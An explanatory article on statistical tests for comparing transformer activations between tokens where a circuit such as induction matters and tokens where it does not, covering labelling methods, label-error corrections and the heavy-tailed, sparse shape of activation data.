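# Statistical tests for whether activations differ between tokens where a circuit matters and tokens where it does not

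## What is compared, and what a test can say

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it as well as its behaviour. Findings often assign a function to part of a network. For example, one neuron tracks quotation marks, or a group of components continues repeated phrases. Researchers often support such a finding by comparing activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. They mark the places in the text where the function matters and show that the part is more active there than elsewhere.

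There is no standard procedure for comparing activations between the two groups of tokens, although the task resembles the two-sample problem taught in introductory statistics courses. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, notes that there is no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. One task it proposes for statisticians is to develop a framework for testing circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

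### From text to activations

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for the next token.

Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for every token. It starts from a stored vector for that vocabulary entry, the embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then revises the vector, and each layer does so by addition. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

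$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ from its feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position $i$ into probabilities for token $i+1$.

The MLP works on each position separately. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes for small transformers. At each position, a head gives the current token and each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then adds information from those tokens to the current vector in proportion to their weights. A head "attends" to the tokens with large weights.

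An activation is any number or vector that the network computes at one token position. The simplest statistical tests need one number per token, and the unit being compared is the source of that number. A neuron produces a single number by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the residual stream at that position. An attention head writes a vector, so the researcher has to choose a score, such as the vector's length or the attention weight on a particular earlier token. Projecting the residual stream onto a chosen direction also gives one number per token.

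Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero at any given token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the list's usual length as 16 to 128 times that of the model's own vectors. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

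A circuit is larger than any of these units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. The nodes are features, or components such as heads and MLPs, and the edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers usually compare activations at one node at a time, but the claim they support with the comparison is usually about the circuit.

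### Induction as an example

The best-known circuit in language models continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", after which the circuit raises the probability of "sat". In general, if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which does not help.

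The mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information forward. The vector at the first "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer matches the current token against those traces. The match is at "sat", so the head attends there.
3. The later head copies what it finds, which raises the model's score for "sat" as the next token.

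The later head is the induction head itself. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until an earlier layer supplies some. When the current token has no earlier copy, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and, according to Elhage and colleagues, does nothing. It is therefore reasonable to look for a difference in activation between tokens that have an earlier copy and tokens that don't.

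The second "cat" is therefore a relevant token, because the circuit matters for the model's output there, while the first "cat" is irrelevant. The simplest definition of relevance here is the in-context bigram from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), in which a pair of tokens occurs once and the first token of the pair then appears again. The paper also extends the definition to longer repeated sequences.

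This example uses an invented data set of 100 documents with 500 tokens each. Ten tokens in each document are relevant to induction, which gives 1,000 relevant tokens (2%) and 49,000 irrelevant ones (98%). For any one unit, such as the length of the vector that a candidate induction head writes, the data are 1,000 numbers from relevant tokens and 49,000 from irrelevant ones. All results computed from this data set are illustrations and do not describe any actual model.

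### Existence, size and function

A significance test provides evidence on whether the two columns of activations differ in distribution, and an effect size measures how much they differ. Neither shows that the unit performs the function attributed to it. To establish that, researchers normally intervene on the network, for example by switching the unit off and watching the output.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept only when all of this holds. A p-value for the difference in mean activation between "blue" and other tokens would support only a small part of that conclusion.

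A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that relevant and irrelevant tokens have the same mean activation. The researcher summarises the data in a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the statistic would have been at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and the level is the long-run rate of false positives that the researcher accepts. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a true difference of a stated size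 exists.

A confidence interval gives more information than a test's reject-or-not result. The usual 95% interval contains the differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. In the long run, 95% of such intervals computed in valid applications would contain the true difference, but this does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

### Why a small p-value is cheap

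Suppose that the unit's mean activation is higher on relevant tokens by 0.1 standard deviations, with the same standard deviation in both groups. Treat all 50,000 tokens as independent observations. The test statistic is then the difference divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{1}{49{,}000}}} \approx \frac{0.1}{0.032} \approx 3.1$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.0017, well below the usual threshold, but the two distributions almost coincide. If both are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen relevant token has a higher activation than a randomly chosen irrelevant one in about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This gap is too small for anyone to use the unit to tell where induction happens.

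With more text, the same test detects even smaller differences. The table gives the z-score for four differences, with the 100 documents and with 1,000 documents of the same make-up. Values beyond about 1.96 are significant at the 0.05 level.

| Difference in means (standard deviations) | z with 100 documents | z with 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
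| 0.50 | 15.7 | 49.5 |

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the relevant tokens, the smaller group. Unlimited irrelevant tokens would raise the z-score only from 3.1 to 3.2, so a researcher who wants more precision needs more relevant ones. The size of the smaller group also limits the test's power. With 100 documents, the test detects a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations about 88% of the time and a true difference of 0.05 about 35% of the time, so a non-significant result does not prove that the groups are alike.

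The null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is also hardly credible for a trained network. A repeated token can never be the first token of its document, and some words recur far more often than others, so any unit slightly sensitive to position or vocabulary will have somewhat different means in the two groups. Whether the test rejects then depends largely on the amount of text. Greenland and colleagues note that in large studies, very minor effects or small violations of the assumptions can produce significant results, and that a small p-value does not show which assumption is wrong. In the calculation above, independence is an obvious candidate, since tokens from one document share a subject, an author and much of their context.

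The confidence interval is more useful here. For the observed difference of 0.1 standard deviations, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. If the independence assumption held, this would show that the difference probably exists and is small. Even for professionals, these two points need to be stated separately. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. Participants commonly confused statistical significance with practical relevance, and confidence intervals reduced some misreadings but did not eliminate them.

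### Why a large difference is not yet a function

A unit can be strongly active on relevant tokens and still not influence the model's output. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that a later layer may cancel what the unit has written. They therefore treat high activation as a first screen for candidates and rely on more rigorous methods to determine whether those candidates affect the output.

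A circuit can also depend on a component that behaves much the same at relevant and irrelevant tokens. In the induction circuit, the earlier head attends mainly to the preceding token throughout the text, so its attention pattern should differ little between the two groups. The information used at the second "cat" was written several positions back, at the first "sat", which is labelled irrelevant. A comparison at the relevant tokens would be more likely to detect the induction head and could miss the earlier head entirely.

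Olsson and colleagues claimed strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the text gets longer) in small attention-only models. For large models with MLPs, they described the evidence for the same claim as correlational and open to confounding. Later experiments intervened in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, blocking the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads.

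### Where the comparison comes from

Neuroscientists have long located functions in the brain by contrasting activity under two conditions. Because anatomy varies from person to person, they define each person's language system as the regions that respond more to sentences than to a matched control, such as strings of nonwords. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same contrast to a language model, with a t-test for every unit.

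A second line of work began within machine learning, and Barez and colleagues trace it to studies from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers in language processing. Researchers inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotes, brackets, line length or negation. More recent work replaces inspection by eye with calculation. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers averaged each neuron's activation over texts in two contrasting styles, such as positive and negative, and selected the neurons with a much higher average for one style. Another study scored SAE features by how often and how strongly they fired around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", to find features involved in reasoning.

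Another well-known warning about such contrasts comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis common at the time found locations in the brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a great many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated with the reviewer's sentiment at p < 0.05, even though the network had not been trained. Correcting for the number of tests removes these findings. The harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network produces.

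## How tokens are labelled relevant or irrelevant

In the invented data set, the 1,000 relevant tokens are known. In practice, researchers have to find them, and the text alone is not enough because relevance depends on what the network does at each token. They use a substitute for relevance, such as the token's place in a prompt template, a rule about the surrounding text, an annotator's judgement, or the measured effect of switching the circuit off. These methods can label the same token differently, and their errors change the size of the difference that the test finds.

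### Fixed positions in a prompt template

When every prompt follows the same template, a sentence pattern with slots, the researcher can decide once which parts matter and label each token by its position. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes five single-token roles that earlier researchers marked by hand in IOI prompts: the indirect object, the two mentions of the subject, the token after the subject's first mention, and the last token.

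Token positions depend on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Another template reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. GPT-2 small has a token for the last two digits of a year, and it passed on every prompt. Llama-3-8B splits a year into three digits and one digit, so it has no position for the "last two digits of the first year", and it passed on no prompts.

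A template can also mark too few tokens as relevant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) study copying with 21-token sequences: five random words, a target, ten distractors, and the same five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They score only the last position, but induction can operate at all five repeated words because each has an earlier copy with a known successor. Labelling only the last position relevant would put four induction tokens in the irrelevant group.

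Haklay and colleagues use a schema for less uniform prompts, which do not line up token by token. A schema is a list of roles that come in the same order in every prompt. Each role covers a run of consecutive tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one role. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both have the role of subject, although one is longer. The method scores each connection at the actual tokens, adds up the scores within each role, and averages the sums over prompts.

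Scoring token positions separately affects which connections rank highest. When Haklay and colleagues let positive and negative scores at different positions of an IOI prompt cancel, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections in GPT-2 small changed. By comparison, the rankings a single method produced on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

A schema supplies roles, but the researcher still has to decide which roles are relevant and how to combine the tokens of a long span, since a sum would make longer spans look more active. A schema also has a fixed order, so prompts that begin "When John and Mary" need a different schema from those that begin "When Mary and John". Haklay and colleagues also had a language model write and apply schemas. A human agreed with its assignment of spans in 81.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the model. One of these schemas put all four digits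 of the first year into a single span, whereas the human version separated the century from the last two digits.

### A rule for ordinary text

A rule labels every token in a tokenized text without human judgement, sometimes using word counts from the training data. For induction, the best-known rule comes from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which defines an "associative recall (AR) hit" as the second token of a pair that appeared earlier in the same text and at most 1,250 times in training. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which the model could have memorised.

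The share of tokens that the rule selects varies with the text. Arora and colleagues found 6.4% in the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, applied a similar limit to educational web pages and found 1.7%, close to the 2% in the running example. They attribute part of the gap between 6.4% and 1.7% to the corpus and the tokenizer. *Just read twice* (2024) restricts one analysis to repeats at least 1,024 tokens apart, which would leave no relevant tokens in 500-token documents.

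Using this rule to compare activations requires shifting its labels one token earlier. The AR hit is the token the model should predict, such as the second "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", but the induction head acts at the token before it, the second "cat".

The rule also depends on the next token, which is not part of the network's input at the current position. If the text continues with "The cat ran", there is no AR hit after the second "cat". Yet every activation at that "cat" is the same as in the version with "sat", because attention heads draw only on the current and earlier tokens, so no unit could separate the two cases. For comparing activations, it is therefore better to require only that the first token of the pair recurs, as the in-context bigram definition does.

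Arora and colleagues call their rule a simple heuristic, because nobody knows which predictions in raw text require recall. They note that models often need to match looser repetitions, such as pairs of synonyms. The rule labels these irrelevant, along with repeated common pairs on which the induction head may well be active.

### Annotators and word lists

Many functions have no rule that identifies the relevant tokens. For example, no pattern of tokens defines a writer changing their mind or a model inventing a date. Instead, a person or a language model reads the text and marks passages, and the researcher converts the marks into token labels. Researchers know the most about this method's error rates when it is used to label hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up.

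In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search label names, dates and citations as supported or unsupported. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, this method caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Human labels are also imperfect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.46 among three annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

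Converting marked passages into token labels introduces further errors. Obeso and colleagues point out that in a marked span such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. *LEMON* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, labels a token incorrect if any of its characters overlaps a marked span. This rule deliberately favours labelling too many tokens over missing some. Unclear boundaries can lower label quality even when the annotator has found the right error. Human raters in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the accuracy of marked spans at 4.69 out of 5 in mathematics and science but 4.40 in computer code, and the paper attributes the lower score to token boundaries.

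Labelling tokens with a word list takes less work. A researcher interested in backtracking, where a writer revises an earlier step, might label the tokens around "wait" as relevant. This misses backtracking that is worded differently and includes uses of "wait" where nobody revises anything. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) removed such cue words from passages that still contained backtracking. Features from two SAEs trained on single tokens then detected under 5% of the passages, while an SAE trained on longer chunks detected 66%. The token-level features apparently depended on the cue words. With labels from a word list, their activations would have differed greatly between relevant and irrelevant tokens, and they would have looked like backtracking features.

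The coarsest labels depend only on which corpus a text comes from. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares feature activations between reasoning texts and other texts, using one number per text. This is reasonable for comparing texts, but if every token were given its text's label, each "the" in a mathematical proof would count as reasoning.

### Measured effects and circular labels

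The remaining method ablates the circuit, or switches it off, and records how much the model's output changes at each token, for instance in the log-probability of the correct next token. Tokens with a large change are labelled relevant. This method comes closest to the definition of relevance, although ablation has problems as evidence of function, which a later section covers. The method fails badly when the researcher labels tokens by the effect of ablating the same unit whose activations they then compare.

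Let $a_t$ be the unit's activation at token $t$ and $M$ the output measure. If the researcher replaces $a_t$ with another value $a_t^*$, the change in $M$ is, to first order,

$$\Delta_t \approx (a_t^* - a_t)\,g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_t},$$

where the gradient $g_t$ measures how sensitive the output is to the activation. Haklay and colleagues use the same approximation to score connections. Setting the unit to zero means $a_t^* = 0$, so

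$$\Delta_t \approx -a_t\,g_t.$$

The size of the effect is the size of the activation times the size of the gradient, so tokens with large effects tend to have large activations regardless of what the unit does.

Suppose that a unit's activations over the 50,000 tokens follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so that most values are small and a few are large. Suppose also that the gradient sizes follow the same distribution, independently of the activations, so that a token's activation does not predict how sensitive the output is to the unit there. If we label as relevant the 1,000 tokens with the largest product of activation and gradient size, their mean activation is about 3.3, compared with 0.95 for the rest. The labelling alone produces this difference of more than two standard deviations.

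The problem is worse for SAE features because setting a feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already zero. Every token that passes the cut-off is therefore one where the feature fires. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this but selects tokens where the activation is far from average. For a unit that is usually near zero and occasionally large, these are mostly the same tokens.

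Holding out part of the data does not help when each token's label comes from its own activation, because the held-out tokens are labelled the same way. It does protect against choosing a unit and testing it on the same tokens, a separate problem covered in a later section.

The labels have to come from something other than the activations. They can come from a text rule, such as the one for AR hits, or from the model's behaviour. During training, Lindqvist and Orvieto give extra weight to predictions that benefit from longer context. A researcher could label tokens similarly by running the model on the full text and on a shortened version, then marking the tokens it predicts better with the full text. Context helps for many reasons besides induction, so a more specific version would change only the earlier copy of the current token and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

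Tokens can also be labelled by ablating other components of the circuit instead of the tested unit. To test the induction head, for example, one could label tokens by the effect of ablating the earlier head. This reduces the circularity but does not eliminate it, because the earlier head affects the output through the induction head.

### One label for several circuits

Giving all relevant tokens a single label assumes that the same mechanism operates at each one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by tracing a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on the prompt's wording.

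One attention head in GPT-2 small helps copy the indirect object's name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the prompt, but it receives different signals on the same token in the two cases. When the name comes second, the signals mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, they carry more general cues about sentence structure. The head may be equally active in both cases even though a unit that carries one of the signals is not. Suppose such a unit is one standard deviation more active on relevant tokens for one name order and shows no difference for the other. With equal numbers of prompts, the pooled difference is half a standard deviation, which describes neither group. Franco and colleagues also found that the two sets of signals point in partly opposite directions, so activation along one direction could rise in one group, fall in the other, and average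 out to almost nothing. Reporting results separately for each template would reveal this.

Circuits that look different may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for the same copying task, varying only how common the words were. Even two extractions with words of similar frequency shared only 38.5% to 79.5% of their combined connections, depending on the model. About 1% to 2% of the connections that appeared for only one frequency range were stable across repeated extractions. Yet the circuits largely worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, the connections common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

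If a circuit found on one group of prompts fails on the other, that is better evidence for splitting a label than a difference in structure, which is not sufficient on its own. Labels based on ablating one extracted circuit may also change when the circuit is extracted again. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most extractions, which would make such labels more stable. Their circuits combine all token positions, so the study does not show whether individual positions use different mechanisms.

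### What label errors do to the difference

If labelling errors are unrelated to activation among the truly relevant tokens, and also among the truly irrelevant ones, their effect is easy to calculate. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the true mean activations of relevant and irrelevant tokens. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of tokens labelled relevant that really are, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of tokens labelled irrelevant that really are. Each labelled group is a mixture, with expected means

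$$\text{labelled relevant: } \mathrm{PPV}\,\mu_1 + (1-\mathrm{PPV})\,\mu_0$$

$$\text{labelled irrelevant: } (1-\mathrm{NPV})\,\mu_1 + \mathrm{NPV}\,\mu_0$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (\mathrm{PPV} + \mathrm{NPV} - 1)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

A labelling method might catch 90% of the relevant tokens in the invented data set (its sensitivity) and correctly leave out 98% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). It would label 900 of the 1,000 relevant tokens correctly, but it would also label 980 of the 49,000 irrelevant tokens as relevant. The PPV would be 900/1,880, or 0.479, and the NPV would be 0.998. Only about 48% of the true difference would remain, so the previous section's difference of 0.1 standard deviations would shrink to 0.048. The expected z-score would fall from 3.1 to about 2.0, even though more tokens would carry the relevant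 label.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Share of the difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.479 | 0.998 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 90% |
| 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.094 | 0.995 | 9% |

The last row applies the error rates of Obeso and colleagues' annotation pipeline to the invented data. They measured these rates on names and dates rather than induction tokens, so the 9% is an illustration, not an estimate for their data. The table also shows that when relevant tokens are rare, false alarms reduce the measured difference far more than misses do. A strict rule that finds only half of the relevant tokens preserves 90% of the difference. An inclusive rule like the one in *LEMON* is a poor choice for this comparison, though it may suit a detector that should miss nothing.

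The AUC is the probability that a random relevant token has a higher activation than a random irrelevant one, with ties counted as half. A formula in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) implies that labelling errors multiply the AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, PPV + NPV − 1. In the example, a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as 0.69.

A researcher can check a random sample of tokens labelled relevant, perhaps 200, to estimate the fraction that are truly relevant (the positive predictive value, or PPV). The fraction of tokens labelled irrelevant that are truly irrelevant (the negative predictive value, or NPV) is close to one for any reasonable method, because so few tokens are relevant. Dividing the observed difference in mean activation by PPV + NPV − 1 then gives a corrected estimate, provided that the checks are reliable and the labelling errors are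 unrelated to activation.

The second condition fails for word lists. If a unit responds to the word "wait", its activation is high on tokens the list wrongly labels as backtracking and low on backtracking the list misses. The unit's activation then matches the labels more closely than it matches actual backtracking, so the observed difference is too large. Annotators cause a milder version of this problem if they mainly catch the obvious cases and the unit is most active on those.

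### Cut-offs and the choice of irrelevant tokens

Relevance is often a matter of degree. Arora and colleagues compared attention with architectures that are worse at recall and found the largest gap on the AR hits that had occurred least often in training, so the limit of 1,250 occurrences divides a gradual scale. A relative cut-off can mark tokens as relevant even in a prompt where none matters much. To show a language model which tokens matter, Haklay and colleagues convert importance scores into shares that sum to one and mark every token whose share exceeds $1/n$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. Unless all scores are equal, at least one token always passes.

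When the label is originally a number, such as a drop in log-probability, the researcher can keep the number and test whether activation rises with it. If two groups are necessary, it is best to choose the cut-off before looking at the activations and to repeat the analysis with a few other cut-offs. Dropping tokens with intermediate values makes both groups purer, but the result then describes only the extremes and usually exaggerates the difference in the text as a whole.

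The irrelevant group can be a random sample of tokens or a set of near misses. A random sample represents ordinary text, so it can show how well a unit picks out relevant tokens in practice. But most of its tokens have little in common with the relevant ones, so a unit can separate the groups by responding to any part of the pattern. Near misses have most parts of the pattern but lack the defining one. In the induction example, changing the first sentence to "The dog sat on the mat" removes the earlier "cat" and leaves the later one in the same position. Keeping the token and its position fixed matters for rival explanations discussed in a later section. For their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues replace the five repeated words with random words of similar frequency.

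Near misses can reveal weaknesses that a comparison of repeated tokens with random ones cannot. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared ordinary attention with models that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, using rare tokens whose first mention was at least 512 tokens back. The compressed models' loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than that of ordinary attention when the same token preceded both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 higher when a new token preceded the second. The compressed models' weakness therefore lies mainly in using a matching cue.

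A sample of near misses cannot replace a sample of random tokens, because near misses are much rarer in ordinary text. They are also more likely to be mislabelled. For example, a loose repetition may engage the circuit even though the rule labels it irrelevant. If this happens for a fifth of the near misses, the NPV is 0.8, and the observed difference is a fifth smaller than the true one, even if every token labelled relevant is labelled correctly.

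## What transformer activations look like as data

Few transformer activations are well suited to a t-test between the two groups of labeled tokens. The test works best when both groups have roughly bell-shaped distributions and no single value is large enough to move a group's mean much. But many units are zero or nearly zero on most tokens, some take values thousands of times their typical size, and the first token of a text often differs from all the others.

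### Units that are zero on most tokens

SAE features are the clearest case. In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE computes its features as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the model's activation vector, $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The simplest choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK SAEs go further and keep only the $k$ largest positive values at each token, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. The result is never negative, and for most features it is exactly zero on the great majority of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) already calls a feature dense when it fires on more than 10%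 of tokens.

In a TopK SAE, a feature can be zero only because $k$ other features were larger at that token. A difference in its activation between relevant and irrelevant tokens may therefore come from changes in the other features.

Whether a neuron is ever exactly zero depends on its nonlinear function. *BitSparse* (2026) measured neurons that apply ReLU and square the result, and found that 92.7% of activations in Nemotron-H-8B were zero. Most current models use SwiGLU neurons instead, which multiply two numbers:

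$$s = (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

The second factor acts as a gate. It is close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative but almost never exactly zero.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these small values a model needs. They kept the largest neuron activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Gemma3-1B retained 99% of its accuracy with up to 50% of activations set to zero, and Gemma3-27B with up to 74%. Although the models can do without many of these activations, the data have no natural cutoff above which a SwiGLU neuron counts as firing, so a researcher who reports how often it fires has to choose a threshold and should state it.

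Some summary statistics can hide differences between groups when many activations are zero. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of relevant tokens and 1% of irrelevant ones, with the same distribution of values whenever it fires. The median is zero in both groups, so comparing medians shows no difference. The AUC is only 0.645, because both activations are zero in 69% of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant token. Yet the feature fires 30 times as often on relevant tokens, so some tests compare how often a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

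### Heavy tails and outlier dimensions

Units that are not sparse usually have heavy tails: extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average of $((x-\mu)/\sigma)^4$, which equals 3 for a normal distribution. In one fine-tuned model, *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports that kurtosis rises from 9 at the embeddings to 271 at layer 11, while the variance only roughly doubles. A single kurtosis for a whole layer can be misleading, because pooling coordinates with different scales produces heavy tails even if each coordinate is normal. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures each coordinate separately and still finds values above 30 in parts of Qwen2.5, compared with less than 10 in models that use linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that takes less compute.

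Some coordinates are large on almost every token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ranked all last-layer activations by size over 50,000 text fragments. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median activation is in the top 1%. Eight models had between 4 (OPT-13B) and 38 (Qwen-14B) such dimensions, out of several thousand. In most of the models, these dimensions help predict common words. Setting all 36 to zero in Pythia-12B reduced its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%.

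An outlier dimension often consists of a large constant plus a small part that varies with the input. Simon and colleagues compare the two across a whole layer with the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\mu$ holds the mean of each coordinate and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The ratio is below 1 in GPT-2 but about 15 in AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. When one coordinate is compared between two groups of tokens, the constant doesn't affect the difference in means or the AUC, but it does affect ratios. If a coordinate averages 101 on relevant tokens and 100 on irrelevant ones, describing it as "1% more active" is not useful, because the 100 is a constant offset. The constant also changes the angle between two vectors, but not the distance between them, which depends most on the coordinates that vary most. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language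 Models* (2026), the coordinate with the largest variance accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A massive activation is a huge value in one coordinate at only a few tokens, whereas an outlier dimension is large on most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for values above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A short text produced at most four in that model, always in the same two coordinates and at the first token or the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they appeared only at the first token. In Mistral-7B, they also appeared at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

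Massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced those in LLaMA2-7B with their averages, the model predicted text as well as before, but setting them to zero destroyed its predictions. The model apparently uses them as constants and stores them at tokens that carry little meaning.

Attention concentrates on the same tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. For example, an induction head may attend to the first token when it finds no match. A head's attention weight on the first token is therefore often high for reasons unrelated to that token's content.

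Massive activations are still widespread. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 released versions of open models on 5,000 texts in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, and 20 of the versions met the 2024 definition. The largest values ranged from about 120 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it, and model size did not explain the differences. Published maxima also seem to depend on the sample. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, but other researchers found massive activations in that model for almost any first token. The lower maximum could be due to a sample that left out first tokens.

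Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to token position. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards a direction that an MLP in an early layer amplifies enormously. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers until a late layer cancels it. Over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first in a text. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so they develop massive activations in a similar way.

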